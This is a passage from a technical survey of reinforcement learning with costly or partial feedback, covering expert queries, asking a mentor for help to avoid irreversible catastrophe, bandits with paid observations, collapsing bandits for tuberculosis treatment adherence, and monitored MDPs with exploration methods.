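Learning without queries never helped, and in the gridworld it did considerable harm. An agent that learned this way found out how states follow one another but still had to guess which were worth reaching. The agent with queries did best on every problem, partly because the expert made many of its decisions. In Hallway, this agent was still asking the expert at nearly every step after 50 repetitions, so Doshi-Velez and colleagues told it in advance which states could follow which. The figures for Hallway come from this easier version.

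Experiments in 2012 used six problems with up to 26 states, with ten runs of 5,000 interactions each. By the end, the agent that could query the expert had a reward 60 higher than the agent that could not in Tiger and 125 higher in the gridworld, but the two were nearly level in Shuttle. The querying agent generally asked less as it learned. Its reward sometimes dipped on problems that require an exact sequence of moves. Learning the rewards was the hardest part, and doing so from policy queries alone started to become intractable in larger worlds.

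In a small dialogue task with only four possible models, the best way to use queries could also be computed exactly. Having queries hardly changed the median reward but made bad runs much rarer. The Bayes-risk rule did about as well as the exact solution.

### Asking without a model

In *Learning to Explore and Exploit in POMDPs*, Cai, Liao and Carin (2009) describe an agent that sees its rewards and learns two policies directly from experience, without candidate models. The primary policy chooses ordinary actions. The auxiliary policy determines whether the agent follows the primary policy or explores, either by acting at random or by asking the expert. For each policy, the agent divides the possible histories into a small number of regions, ten in the experiments, and learns what to do in each.

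In every region, the auxiliary policy starts with a credit of 1 for following the primary policy and a larger credit, $u_1$, for exploring. Reaching the goal adds to the first credit. Each query reduces the exploration credit by an amount proportional to the query's price, and the agent stops asking in that region when almost none is left. A higher price therefore makes the agent stop sooner. Unlike in the Bayes-risk rule, the agent never compares the price with the loss that an answer would prevent.

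Cai and colleagues prove that either the primary policy is within $\varepsilon$ of the best return or, with probability at least $\varepsilon(1-\gamma)/R_{\max}$, the agent will explore in a situation it has not yet met. With $\varepsilon=1$, $\gamma=0.95$ and a highest reward of 10, that lower bound is only 0.005. The proof also assumes that $u_1$ is large enough for the agent to have learned the best policy wherever it has stopped exploring, but they have no formula for how large it must be.

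The experiments used only Shuttle. With random exploration, the agent reached the best policy after about 1,500 episodes for $u_1=2$ and 2,500 for $u_1=20$, but had not reached it after 3,000 for $u_1=200$. Runs with an expert lasted 100 episodes. Raising the penalty for a query from 1 to 3 made the agent ask less often but hardly slowed its learning. Asking too often did not harm the learned policy, because the expert's action was always correct.

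### When the expert is wrong

The experts in both sets of experiments were planners that had the true model. Doshi-Velez and colleagues' agent allowed for a 30% error rate, but they assumed the expert it learned from was optimal. The allowance also treats errors as independent, whereas a person with a false belief will repeat the same mistake. If the shortcut ruins the floor but the expert recommends it three times, the robot becomes 97% sure that the shortcut is harmless.

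*When (and How) to Trust the Expert* (Berthelot, Preux and Akrour, 2026) tested five ways of learning from imperfect experts. The experts were ordinary controllers that the agent could consult without penalty throughout training, and the agent saw its rewards. No method was best on all four tasks. In an aircraft task with a weak expert, an agent that learned alone scored −6,099, while four of the five methods scored more than 9,200. In a task with four water tanks, the expert was 98% as good as an agent that learned alone. That agent scored 243.1, and the methods scored between 237.2 and 250.4.

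One method, IBRL, takes either its own action or the expert's, whichever it estimates to be better. It did significantly worse on the tanks than learning without the expert. Berthelot and colleagues explain that wherever the expert's action looks better, the agent records only the results of that action, so it can't find out that it has overtaken the expert.

### Asking for help to avoid irreversible mistakes

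Advice matters most when the agent can't safely learn by trial and error. Suppose one of two untried actions leads to high reward forever, the other leads to low reward forever, and the choice can't be reversed. Without advice, the agent can only guess. Existing systems for autonomous driving ask for advice when the agent is uncertain, or when a situation is new or resembles an unsafe one, according to *Uncertainty-Aware and Temporally Regulated Expert Advice in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2026).

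Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, analyse asking for help in new situations. In each of $T$ rounds, the agent sees an input and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, but the agent never sees these probabilities. The agent's chance of getting through all the rounds is the product of the probabilities for the actions taken. Regret is the mentor's chance minus the agent's, whether or not the mentor is optimal.

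Under an assumption called local generalization, the agent can apply the mentor's advice to similar inputs. If it uses the advice for input $x'$ at input $x$, its chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round differs from the mentor's by at most $L$ times the distance between the inputs. Even under this assumption, the worst-case regret approaches 1 if the share of rounds in which the agent queries the mentor shrinks to zero as $T$ grows, meaning that the mentor is safe but the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe.

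The proof divides the inputs into many small sections, each with its own correct action. With a million rounds, 10,000 sections of the interval from 0 to 1, and $L=1$, a wrong action adds only 1/40,000 to the risk on average. But an agent with 1,000 queries can learn the correct action in at most 1,000 sections. If it guesses in the others, it is wrong about 450,000 times, and its chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout is about $e^{-11.25}$, or 1 in 77,000.

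The agent can do well if the mentor's policy comes from a known class that would be simple enough to learn if mistakes were harmless. Plaut and colleagues' algorithm keeps a weight for each candidate policy and lowers it when the policy disagrees with the mentor. In each round, it draws a policy according to these weights and considers the action that policy would take. The agent asks for help if the mentor has never recommended that action for a sufficiently similar input. The weights limit the number of mistakes, and the similarity check limits how bad each one is. With inputs of $n$ dimensions, regret shrinks as $T^{-1/(2n+1)}$ and the number of queries grows as $T^{(4n+1)/(4n+2)}$, up to constants and logarithms.

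That paper left open whether the same is possible in an MDP where some actions are irreversible and the agent must also earn reward. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, proved that it is, even with infinitely many states and no resets. They split the agent's regret into the loss from acting differently from the mentor in the states it visits and the loss from reaching worse states than the mentor would have. One mistake can lower the reward at every later step, so the total probability of making a mistake has to shrink to zero as $T$ grows. Regret and the number of queries both grow as $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$.

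Leaving out constants and logarithms, these rates give the following values for a million steps:

| | 1 dimension | 10 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding catastrophe (2024): added risk | 0.01 | 0.52 |
| Avoiding catastrophe (2024): share of rounds with a query | 10% | 72% |
| MDP (2025): reward lost per step, out of 1 | 0.03 | 0.53 |
| MDP (2025): share of steps with a query | 3% | 53% |

With ten dimensions, the agent would ask at more than half of all steps and could still do badly. Plaut and colleagues say that the method is not ready for practical use. It also needs a perfect measure of how unfamiliar a state is, which nobody knows how to build. It guarantees only that the agent will do almost as well as the mentor. Kosoy showed in 2019 that, in worlds with finitely many states, an agent can do better than its mentor if the mentor acts safely and sometimes takes the best action.

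*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) drops the similarity measure. True rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent considers it possible for them to fall to $-L$, where $L$ is large. It considers every computable world and gives more weight to simpler ones. In some of these worlds, any event that has never happened before makes every later reward $-L$. When the agent's predicted value falls to −1 or below, a mentor takes over.

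Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent never causes an event before a mentor does if $L\ge 2^{K+C}$, where $K$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that recognises the event and $C$ is a constant. Their bound on the expected number of times a mentor takes over for safety is finite but proportional to $L$, so guarding against an event with a $K$ one bit larger doubles the bound. Mentors also take over at random so that the agent can learn from them. With a discount factor of 0.95, the schedule in the proof still has mentors acting on almost a third of the steps around step one million. Learning from them lets the agent eventually do at least about as well as its best mentor at almost all steps. The agent is not computable. It also avoids simple beneficial actions that no mentor has taken, because it can't tell good new events from bad ones.

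Some deployed systems may have no mentor to ask. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) studies an agent that can only act or abstain. Abstaining earns 0 and reveals nothing, while acting earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. The paper shows that an agent that always acts in the first round can have infinite expected regret. If every input is far from the familiar ones, no algorithm can guarantee that its average regret shrinks to zero. When the inputs come independently from a fixed distribution, a cautious algorithm that explores only near familiar inputs can guarantee that it does, although its regret bound grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

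## Bandits in which the agent chooses what to observe

An agent can find the best action without seeing a reward if it can ask an expert. Otherwise, it has to try actions and compare their rewards. The simplest model of this is the multi-armed bandit, named after a row of slot machines. In each of $T$ rounds, the agent plays one of $K$ arms and receives a random reward, usually between 0 and 1. Each arm has a fixed average reward, which the agent doesn't know. Playing an arm has no effect on later rounds, so a bandit is an MDP with a single state.

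Regret is the expected reward the agent loses by not playing the best arm in every round. In an ordinary bandit, the agent sees only the reward of the arm it plays, so it must sometimes play an arm that looks worse to find out whether it is. It always sees this reward, and nothing is deducted from its total for the observation. Some newer models deduct an amount when the agent observes a reward. In others, each arm has a hidden state that keeps changing, and the agent sees the state only when it acts on that arm.

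### Paying to see rewards

Krueger, Evans and colleagues (2020), in *Active Reinforcement Learning*, studied "active" bandits, in which the agent always receives its reward but sees it only if it pays a price $c$. They had human feedback in mind. It is hard to write down a reward function for driving through a busy city, but a person can judge single actions as they happen, and each judgement takes up that person's time. The regret includes what the agent spends on queries:

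$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(\mu^*-R_t+c\,Q_t\big)\Big],$$

where $\mu^*$ is the average reward of the best arm, $R_t$ is the reward in round $t$, and $Q_t$ is 1 if the agent pays to see it and 0 otherwise.

A query can only improve later choices, so the agent should make all its queries at the start. If it waits a round, it learns nothing in the meantime and has fewer rounds left in which to use what it learns later. *The Price of Knowledge* (Schur, Lago and Fiez, 2026) proves that querying first never increases the expected regret. Given any strategy that mixes rounds with and without a query, a new strategy can simulate it, play all the rounds with a query first, then pick one of the actions from the other rounds at random and repeat it to the end. The agent learns nothing in rounds without a query, so moving them to the end doesn't change the expected regret.

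The hard part is deciding when to stop querying. A rule that looks only one query ahead stops too early, because a single observation rarely changes which arm looks best. The 70% test in the two-state bet was worthless on its own for the same reason. An exact calculation must consider on the order of $T^{2K}$ beliefs, which is $10^{16}$ for two arms and 10,000 rounds.

Krueger and colleagues instead propose a "mind-changing cost heuristic". It estimates how many queries in a row, $\hat m$, the agent would need before another arm could catch up with the current favourite. The agent keeps querying as long as $c\,\hat m$ is less than a constant $\alpha$ times the regret it expects from committing to the favourite now. For example, if an arm trails by 0.1 after 20 observations, their formula gives $\hat m=2\times(21\times0.1)^2$, or 9 after rounding up. With $c=2$ and $\alpha=1$, the agent continues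 if its expected regret from committing is more than 18.

In tests with 10,000 rounds and prices of 2 and 50, the heuristic did not quite beat the best rival at either price, but it was more reliable across prices. Tucker, Biddulph and colleagues (2023), in *Bandits with Costly Reward Observations*, found that the heuristic commits early, often to the wrong arm. This does little harm when the arms are almost equal or few rounds remain. With larger gaps between arms and longer runs, the heuristic lost to their own rule, which queries only when this would lower an upper bound on the remaining regret by more than $c$.

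Tucker and colleagues also applied their rule to recommending news articles, where the agent knows something about each user and chooses which users to get feedback on, giving up some reward each time. On data from Yahoo's front page, the rule earned as much reward as a regression model that was given all the data without giving up any reward for it.

Krueger and colleagues extended the problem to MDPs with hidden rewards, where some queries are useless however uncertain the agent is. For example, every game of chess passes through the opening position, so knowing the reward there can't change any decision. In a Y-shaped corridor, an algorithm that estimated the value of information state by state did well because it didn't query rewards in the part that every path crosses. In a straight chain it queried too often, and when queries carried a large penalty, an agent that never queried did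 remarkably well. Schulze and Evans (2018), in *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, planned queries by searching a tree of possible futures, but Tucker and colleagues note that the computation limited their bandit tests to 40 steps. Monitored MDPs later generalised the problem by letting a separate process determine whether the agent sees a reward.

### Why paying makes regret grow faster

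A rough calculation shows how much the agent should observe. Suppose it spreads $m$ observations evenly over the $K$ arms. Each arm gets $m/K$ of them, which leaves an error of about $\sqrt{K/m}$ in its estimated average. The arm the agent then chooses may fall short of the best one by about that much in every round, so the total loss is roughly

$$T\sqrt{\frac{K}{m}}+c\,m.$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $m$ to zero gives

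$$m=K^{1/3}\Big(\frac{T}{2c}\Big)^{2/3},\qquad\text{with a total loss of about }1.9\,(cK)^{1/3}\,T^{2/3}.$$

At this point, the agent loses twice as much through wrong choices as it spends on observations. With 10 arms, a price of 1 and 10,000 rounds, it should buy about 630 observations and expect to lose about 1,890 in total. This calculation leaves out the reward lost by playing poor arms while observing them. That loss is at most 1 per observation, so including it would be like raising the price and wouldn't change the power of $T$.

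In an ordinary bandit, the worst-case regret grows only as $\sqrt{KT}$. The difference comes from arms that are almost equally good. Telling apart two arms whose averages differ by $\Delta$ takes about $1/\Delta^2$ observations. In an ordinary bandit, each one loses the agent at most $\Delta$, so finding the better arm costs about $1/\Delta$. If the agent pays $c$ each time, the bill is about $c/\Delta^2$. It can also give up and pick an arm blindly, which loses up to $T\Delta$. The worst gap is the one at which both options are equally expensive:

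| | Ordinary bandit | Paid observations |
|---|---|---|
| Worst gap | $T^{-1/2}$ | $(c/T)^{1/3}$ |
| Regret at that gap | $T^{1/2}$ | $c^{1/3}T^{2/3}$ |
| Regret for a million rounds, $c=1$ | 1,000 | 10,000 |

Seldin, Bartlett and colleagues (2014), in *Prediction with Limited Advice and Multiarmed Bandits with Paid Observations*, proved the exact theorem in a harder setting. An adversary may choose the rewards, so an arm that was good yesterday can be bad today, and regret compares the agent with the best single arm in hindsight. In each round, the agent may look at any number of arms, including ones it didn't play, and pays $c$ for each. Their algorithm's regret is at most of the order

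$$(cK\ln K)^{1/3}\,T^{2/3}+\sqrt{T\ln K}.$$

The first term matches the rough calculation except for the logarithm. The second is what remains when $c=0$ and the agent can observe every arm for free. They also proved that no algorithm can improve on this worst-case bound by more than logarithmic factors. Tucker and colleagues found a lower bound of order $c^{1/3}T^{2/3}$ when the agent can only observe the arm it plays, so being able to observe other arms doesn't improve the dependence on $c$ and $T$. Querying first and then stopping is no longer safe against an adversary, who could swap the good and bad arms as soon as the agent stopped observing.

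### When the gaps are fixed or the prices differ

The rate of $T^{2/3}$ is for the worst gap, which shrinks as $T$ grows. If the arms' averages are fixed and $T$ becomes very large, the regret grows only as $\log T$, as in an ordinary bandit. Schur and colleagues prove that each inferior arm then contributes in proportion to

$$\frac{\Delta+c}{\Delta^2}.$$

For an arm with a gap of 0.1, this is 10 if observations are free and 110 if each costs 1. The best arm adds another term, $c/\Delta_{\min}^2$, where $\Delta_{\min}$ is the smallest gap, because the agent also needs observations to confirm that this arm is best. Ties are also a problem, because an agent that insisted on separating two equal arms would incur observation costs forever. *Query-Reward Tradeoffs in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021) proves different lower bounds for problems with one best arm and with several.

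Schur and colleagues also let the price depend on the arm. For example, a short factual answer from a chatbot is cheap to check, while a long legal argument needs an expert. If the arms are unrelated, the sum of the prices replaces $cK$ in the worst-case rate, up to logarithmic factors. If similar arms have similar rewards, the agent can do better by observing cheap arms and inferring the value of similar expensive ones. In simulations with one very expensive arm, the regret of their algorithm hardly changed as that arm's price rose, while the regret of Tucker and colleagues' methods increased. The comparison put those methods at a disadvantage, because they were designed for equal prices and Schur and colleagues ran them with the highest price for every arm.

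An agent may not know whether it faces fixed averages or an adversary. *A Simple and Adaptive Learning Rate for FTRL in Online Learning* (Tsuchiya and Ito, 2024) gives a single algorithm for paid observations with good guarantees in both cases. *Linear contextual bandits with paid observations* (Baudry, Boyer and Rebeschini, 2025) extends this to problems in which the agent first sees $d$ numbers describing the situation, such as a user's profile. Its two algorithms have regret of order $(cKd)^{1/3}T^{2/3}$ against an adversary, up to logarithms. With fixed averages, one of them achieves $\log T$ regret, but its bound becomes poor if some situations are very rare. The other avoids that weakness, but its bound has extra logarithmic factors. Both require the exact probability of each situation, which a real recommendation system would have to estimate.

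### Patients whose state is visible only during a call

In all these models, an observation tells the agent about a fixed average or about rewards it cannot influence. In a restless bandit, each arm has a state that keeps changing whether or not the agent plays it. *Collapsing Bandits and Their Application to Public Health Interventions* (Mate, Killian and colleagues, 2020) uses a restless bandit to model a health worker who looks after $N$ patients and can call only $k$ of them a day. Each patient is either taking their medicine or not, and the worker wants as many as possible to take it. The worker can learn a patient's current state only by calling them, and the call also makes the patient more likely to take the medicine the next day.

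The price of a call is therefore the chance to call someone else. Let $p_1$ be the probability that a patient who is taking the medicine today will take it tomorrow without a call, and $p_0$ the same probability for a patient who is not. With a call, the probabilities are $a_1$ and $a_0$. If the worker's belief that the patient is taking the medicine is $b$, a day without a call changes it to

$$b'=b\,p_1+(1-b)\,p_0.$$

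Suppose $p_1=0.9$, $p_0=0.2$, $a_1=0.95$ and $a_0=0.8$. If a call finds the patient taking the medicine, the belief is 0.95 the next day, then 0.87, then 0.81. If the call finds that the patient has stopped, the belief is 0.80, then 0.76, then 0.73. Both sequences drift towards 0.67 until the next call "collapses" the uncertainty again. The belief depends only on what the last call found and how long ago it was, so a 180-day course of treatment involves at most 360 beliefs per patient, besides the initial one.

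### The Whittle index

The worker has to compare all the patients at once, and the number of combined beliefs grows exponentially with the number of patients. Peter Whittle proposed a way to avoid this in 1988. Suppose the worker received a subsidy $\lambda$ for each day they did not call a given patient. The Whittle index of the patient's current belief is the smallest subsidy at which a call is no longer worthwhile. The worker calculates this index for each patient separately and calls the $k$ patients with the highest indices.

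The idea comes from replacing the daily limit with a limit on the average number of calls. Every call then carries the same penalty, so the worker can decide about each patient separately. The resulting rule is not always optimal under the real daily limit, but Mate and colleagues cite a proof that it approaches the optimum as the number of patients grows while the share called each day stays the same.

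Niño-Mora and Pellitero García (2026), in *A belief-state restless bandit model for treatment adherence*, study a simpler case in which the index has an explicit formula. A call gets the patient to take the medicine that day, whatever their state was. After that, the patient lapses with one fixed probability per day and recovers without help with another. Let $x_i$ be the probability that the patient has lapsed by day $i$ after a call. To find the index on day $n$, one can look for the subsidy at which calling every $n$ days and calling every $n+1$ days have the same long-run average reward. The solution is

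$$\lambda=n\,x_n-(x_1+\dots+x_{n-1}).$$

Patient A lapses with probability 0.4 and recovers with probability 0.5. Patient B lapses less often, with probability 0.1, but recovers with probability only 0.02.

| Days since last call | A: probability of having lapsed | A: index | B: probability of having lapsed | B: index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.19 | 0.28 |
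| 3 | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.27 | 0.51 |
| 4 | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.33 | 0.78 |

A myopic worker, who considers only the immediate benefit, would call A on day 3, because A is more likely to have lapsed. The Whittle index is higher for B, because A tends to recover within two days without a call, while B, once lapsed, stays off the medicine for 50 days on average. In Niño-Mora and Pellitero García's simulations, the Whittle index was among the best rules, and the myopic rule was sometimes much worse when the worker could make few calls.

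### When a threshold is enough

The index makes sense only if a higher subsidy never turns "leave alone" into "call", a property called indexability. Mate and colleagues prove that this property holds if, for every subsidy, the best plan for a single patient has a threshold. Under a forward threshold, the worker calls when the belief that the patient is taking the medicine is low enough. Under a reverse threshold, the worker calls when that belief is high enough, which makes sense if calls mainly help patients who haven't yet lapsed.

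A call reveals the state, so its value is an average over the two states and is a straight line when plotted against the belief. The value of not calling is convex. A straight line and a convex curve cross at most twice, so the only alternative to a threshold policy is to call at middling beliefs and at neither extreme. Mate and colleagues conjecture that this alternative is never best. Simulations support the conjecture, but Mate and colleagues have not proved it.

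They also give conditions that one can check for a particular patient. A forward threshold is optimal if

$$(p_1-p_0)\big(1+\gamma(a_1-a_0)\big)(1-\gamma)\ \ge\ a_1-a_0,$$

and a reverse threshold is optimal if

$$(p_1-p_0)\Big(1+\frac{\gamma(a_1-a_0)}{1-\gamma}\Big)\ \le\ a_1-a_0.$$

The forward condition requires $a_1-a_0$ to be small, meaning that a call works almost as well on a patient who has lapsed as on one who hasn't. In the example with $p_1=0.9$, the condition holds for discount factors up to about 0.8. It fails at 0.95, where the left side is 0.04 and the right side is 0.15.

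These conditions cover fewer cases than Mate and colleagues suggest. The forward condition never holds if calls have no effect on the patient, because its left side is then $a_1-a_0$ multiplied by a number below 1, but they write that it always holds. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, the left side of the forward condition goes to zero and that of the reverse condition grows without limit, so neither can hold. A threshold may still be optimal in such cases, but the theorems don't guarantee it. These cases include their experiments, which count every day of treatment equally ($\gamma = 1$).

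### Results for tuberculosis patients

If the best plan has a forward threshold, the worker waits a set number of days after finding a patient on the medicine and another set number after finding that they had stopped. Mate and colleagues' algorithm finds each index by equating the average rewards of two plans that differ by one day of waiting. For 200 simulated patients, it ran in 3 seconds, while an earlier general method took 3,708 seconds. Almost the same number of patients stayed on their medicine under both methods.

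The patients' transition probabilities came from daily records of real tuberculosis patients. The records didn't show which patients had received a call, so Mate and colleagues had to assume how much calls help. They simulated 180 days of treatment in which the worker could call 5%, 10% or 15% of the patients each day. The index rule did far better than myopic or random calling. It also worked well on artificial populations in which only a fifth of the patients were known to have an optimal forward threshold.

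A later programme used a restless bandit to schedule real calls to mothers. Niño-Mora and Pellitero García point out that its model treated everyone's state as fully observed. The programme's field trial therefore doesn't test how well the rule works when states are hidden between calls, although *Whittle Index Policy for Three State Collapsing Bandits* (Meshram, Krishna and Kaza, 2026) cites it as evidence that the approach works.

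### Looking and treating in one action

In an ACNO-MDP, the agent chooses its measurement separately from its control action. The health worker can't, because the same action both helps a patient and reveals how they are. The index puts a single value on both effects.

In Niño-Mora and Pellitero García's model, that value comes entirely from the treatment. A call has the same effect whatever the patient's state was, so the worker's belief after it doesn't depend on what they found. In a collapsing bandit, what the worker finds helps them decide whom to call next. Mate and colleagues' experiments give an idea of how much this matters, because they included an "oracle" that was given every patient's state every day but had the same limit on calls. On the tuberculosis data, the index rule did almost as well as the oracle, so a device that reported each patient's state would have added little.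 The oracle had a large advantage in an artificial population where many patients lapsed quickly and calls helped mainly those who were still taking their medicine. There, the worker needs to know who has already lapsed before choosing whom to call.

A two-state model can't represent the difference between a patient who misses an occasional dose and one who has given up treatment. Meshram and colleagues extend the theory to three states. They prove indexability under conditions that can hold even for discount factors close to 1, whereas a 2025 result by Keqin Liu for any finite number of states requires a discount factor below 0.5. In one of their simulations, the agent could act on 10 of 50 identical arms in each round. An arm would spend 80% of its time in the worst state if the agent never acted on it, and 94% in the best state if the agent always did. The immediate gain from acting was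 positive only in the best state, so the myopic rule favoured the arms that needed help least, and the index rule clearly beat it. When the arms differed mainly in the size of their rewards, the two rules performed almost equally well.

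## Rewards that are visible only when monitored

In an active bandit, the agent can see any reward by accepting a penalty. A household robot has less control: it may get feedback only when the owner is home or a sensor is in range, and it may first have to go somewhere or switch something on. *Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues, 2024) models this situation, and counts every reward whether or not the agent sees it. If the robot spills water, the spill is just as bad when the owner is out and gives no feedback.

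### The environment and the monitor

A monitored MDP consists of two linked processes. The environment is an ordinary MDP with a state $s^e$, an action $a^e$ and a reward $r^e$. The monitor has its own state $s^m$, such as "on" or "off", and may have its own action $a^m$, such as asking for feedback. At each step, the agent sees both states and chooses a joint action $(a^e,a^m)$. It always sees the monitor's reward $r^m$, which is negative if monitoring has a price but can also be positive. In place of $r^e$, it receives either the true value or an empty signal, written $\bot$. The agent tries to maximise

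$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\big(r^e_t+r^m_t\big)\Big],$$

which includes the rewards it did not see.

The environment can affect the monitor. For example, the robot may have to stand near a sensor for its reward to be visible. But the monitor never affects the environment's rewards, and an agent that knows this can work out that hiding a spill does not change the reward for spilling.

Parisi and colleagues tested several ways of handling the empty signal on a 3 × 3 grid. The agent earns 1 for reaching the goal and loses 0.2 for each monitored step. In the first version, it can ask to see the reward at any step. The second version adds cells with a penalty of 10. The third keeps these penalties but replaces asking with a button in one corner that switches the monitor on or off. The monitor is randomly on or off at the start. The agent needs it on to learn where the penalties are, but the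 best final policy switches it off if it is on and otherwise leaves the button alone.

All the methods are variants of Q-learning. The table shows which ones found the best policy, with the same outcome in all 100 runs.

| Treatment of the empty signal | Asking | Asking, with penalties | Button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count it as 0 | No | No | No |
| Skip the update | No | No | No |
| Separate values for $r^e$ and $r^m$, added together | Yes | Yes | No |
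| Separate values, environment action chosen first | Yes | Yes | No |
| Fill in the average reward seen before | Yes | Yes | Yes |

An agent that treats the empty signal as a reward of 0 walks through the penalty cells unmonitored, because they seem harmless. It asks for monitoring at the goal, where it sees a net reward of 0.8 instead of 0. An agent that skips the update when the signal is empty learns nothing about unmonitored steps, so it always asks for monitoring, and it moves at random when the button is off.

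Adding separate environment and monitor values fails because each set is calculated for different future behaviour. When the monitor is on, the environment values are higher for the safe path, while the monitor values are higher for a short cut through the penalties, which ends the episode and its charges sooner. In one corner, the action with the highest sum follows neither path, and the agent walks into the wall. Choosing the environment action first, as act-then-measure does with the control action, also fails with the button, because only an environment action can press it and the agent has already chosen that action when it considers the monitor.

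The successful method keeps an average of the rewards seen for each environment state and action, whatever the monitor's state was. Parisi and colleagues prove that it converges to an optimal policy if the agent explores forever, can get from any joint state to any other, and can see each reward in at least one situation. Any reward the monitor shows must also be the true one. Suppose moving from A to B gains 2 and moving back loses 10, while a round trip between B and C gains 1 and loses 1. If the monitor clipped all rewards to between −1 and 1, both round trips would seem to total 0, although the one between A and B loses 8.

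### Why optimism never presses the button

The proof assumes endless exploration but does not provide an efficient way to explore. Many learning algorithms rely on optimism, giving untried actions high values so that the agent tries them and corrects the values that are too high. This works only if the agent sees the reward.

*Exploration With Partially Observable Rewards* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024) illustrates the problem with a corridor that has a small coin at the near end and a large one at the far end. The agent sees what a coin is worth only if it has first pressed a button, which carries a penalty. Suppose the near coin is one step away and worth 0.1, the far coin is five steps away and worth 1, and the discount factor is 0.99. An optimistic agent that initially values both coins at 1 expects 0.99 from the near coin and 0.95 from the far one, and pressing the button would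 lower either total. The agent therefore takes the near coin without pressing the button. Because it doesn't see the coin's value, it keeps its estimate of 1 and does the same in every later episode. It earns about 0.10 per episode, when it could earn 0.95 by going to the far coin.

If monitoring reduces the agent's reward by 0.2 per step, one monitored trip to each coin would reduce it by 1.2 in total. The agent would recover this in its next two trips to the large coin.

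Posterior sampling, which draws one plausible model at random and acts optimally for it, can fail in the same way. In any single model, the agent already knows what the coins are worth, so pressing the button is a waste. The QMDP rule leaves out the value of information for a similar reason.

### Directed exploration

The remedy in *Exploration With Partially Observable Rewards* is to choose where to explore without using the estimated rewards. At step $t$, the agent finds the pair of joint state and joint action it has tried the fewest times, $N_{\min}$. If $\ln t/N_{\min}$ is above a threshold $\bar\beta$, it heads for that pair. Otherwise it takes the action with the highest estimated value.

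To learn how to reach each combination, the agent trains a separate value function with an artificial reward of 1 for reaching that combination and 0 otherwise. The agent always sees this reward, so it can learn even when the environment's reward is hidden. The combinations include pressing the button and collecting each coin with the monitor on, so the agent eventually tries them all.

Suppose the agent can reach any of the $K$ combinations from anywhere in at most $D$ steps on average. The expected share of the first $t$ steps that it spends exploring is then less than

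$$\frac{KD}{t}\Big(\frac{\ln t}{\bar\beta}+1\Big).$$

This shrinks to zero as $t$ grows, while the agent still tries every combination infinitely often. It therefore learns the optimal policy and eventually follows it almost all the time.

The experiments covered eight small environments, each with all rewards visible and with five kinds of monitor, in 100 runs per setting. One monitor hid non-zero rewards at random half the time. To see rewards under the other four, the agent had to ask, press a button, pick the one available expert out of four, or complete a sequence of penalized actions. All the methods filled in missing rewards with a learned average. Optimism performed best when the environment was deterministic and every reward was visible, but it settled on poor policies even when half the rewards were hidden at random. Only directed exploration found the best policy in the vast majority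 of runs with every monitor. Its advantage was not statistically significant in River Swim, where a current pushes the agent away from the larger reward.

These results describe the agent's learned policy, tested in separate episodes without exploration. They exclude the reward lost during learning, which bandit regret would include. On a 6 × 6 grid where the agent can ask, there are 36 × 5 × 2 = 360 combinations. With the threshold of 0.01 used in the experiments, the agent would need at least 470,000 steps before it could stop exploring, but training lasted only 15,000. During training, about 7,500 observations each reduced its reward by 0.2, for a total of 1,500, in a task where the best coin is worth 1.

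### When some rewards can never be seen

An agent cannot learn a reward that no monitor ever shows, however long it explores. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which an agent has three choices. One leads to gold, one to a snake, and the third to either a snake or a treasure chest, but the agent can never see which.

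Let $[M]$ be the set of all tasks that the agent cannot tell apart from the real one, $M$, however long it explores. They differ only in the rewards that are never visible. A minimax-optimal policy has the best worst case over this set:

$$\pi_\downarrow\in\arg\max_\pi\min_{M'\in[M]}V^\pi_{M'}.$$

Raising a reward never lowers a policy's value, so the worst case is the task in which every reward that is never visible has its lowest possible value. The agent therefore avoids the third choice. If every reward is visible in some situation, $[M]$ contains only the real task, so minimax optimality is the same as ordinary optimality.

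The standard ignores how likely the worst case is. If the gold is worth 0.1, the chest 1 and the snake −10, the third choice has a higher expected reward than the gold whenever the chance of a snake is below about 8%, but the minimax agent still takes the gold.

### Pessimism without giving up too early

An agent that assumes the worst about every unseen reward may never find the ones it could see with more effort. Kazemipour and colleagues therefore have the agent alternate between two kinds of episode. In both, it uses a learned model of the transitions, with a bonus for actions it has rarely tried.

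- In an "optimize" episode, the agent gives any reward it has never seen the lowest possible value and tries to earn as much as it can.
- In an "observe" episode, it ignores the task and receives an artificial reward for actions that might reveal an unseen reward.

The artificial reward is an upper estimate of the chance that the reward will appear. After $n$ failed attempts, it is $1-e^{-b/n}$, where a larger $b$ makes the agent slower to give up. For $b=3$, this is 0.26 after 10 failures and 0.03 after 100. If the true chance equaled the estimate, the probability of $n$ failures in a row would be $e^{-3}$, or about 5%.

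The algorithm is within $\varepsilon$ of the minimax-optimal value, with high probability, on all but at most about

$$\frac{SAH}{\varepsilon^3(1-\gamma)^5\rho}$$

steps, up to logarithmic factors. Here $S$ and $A$ are the numbers of joint states and actions, $H$ is the maximum episode length, and $\rho$ is the smallest non-zero chance of seeing a reward. Kazemipour and colleagues prove that the dependence on $1/\rho$ is essentially unavoidable. With a discount factor of 0.99, the factor $(1-\gamma)^5$ alone multiplies the bound by ten billion, so the result shows how the difficulty grows but does not predict how long learning takes.

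The theory places all the observe episodes at the start, which Kazemipour and colleagues consider impractical. In their experiments, they instead let the number of observe episodes grow with the logarithm of the total number of episodes. However, they used a base of 1.005, so nearly all of the first 1,460 episodes are still observe episodes.

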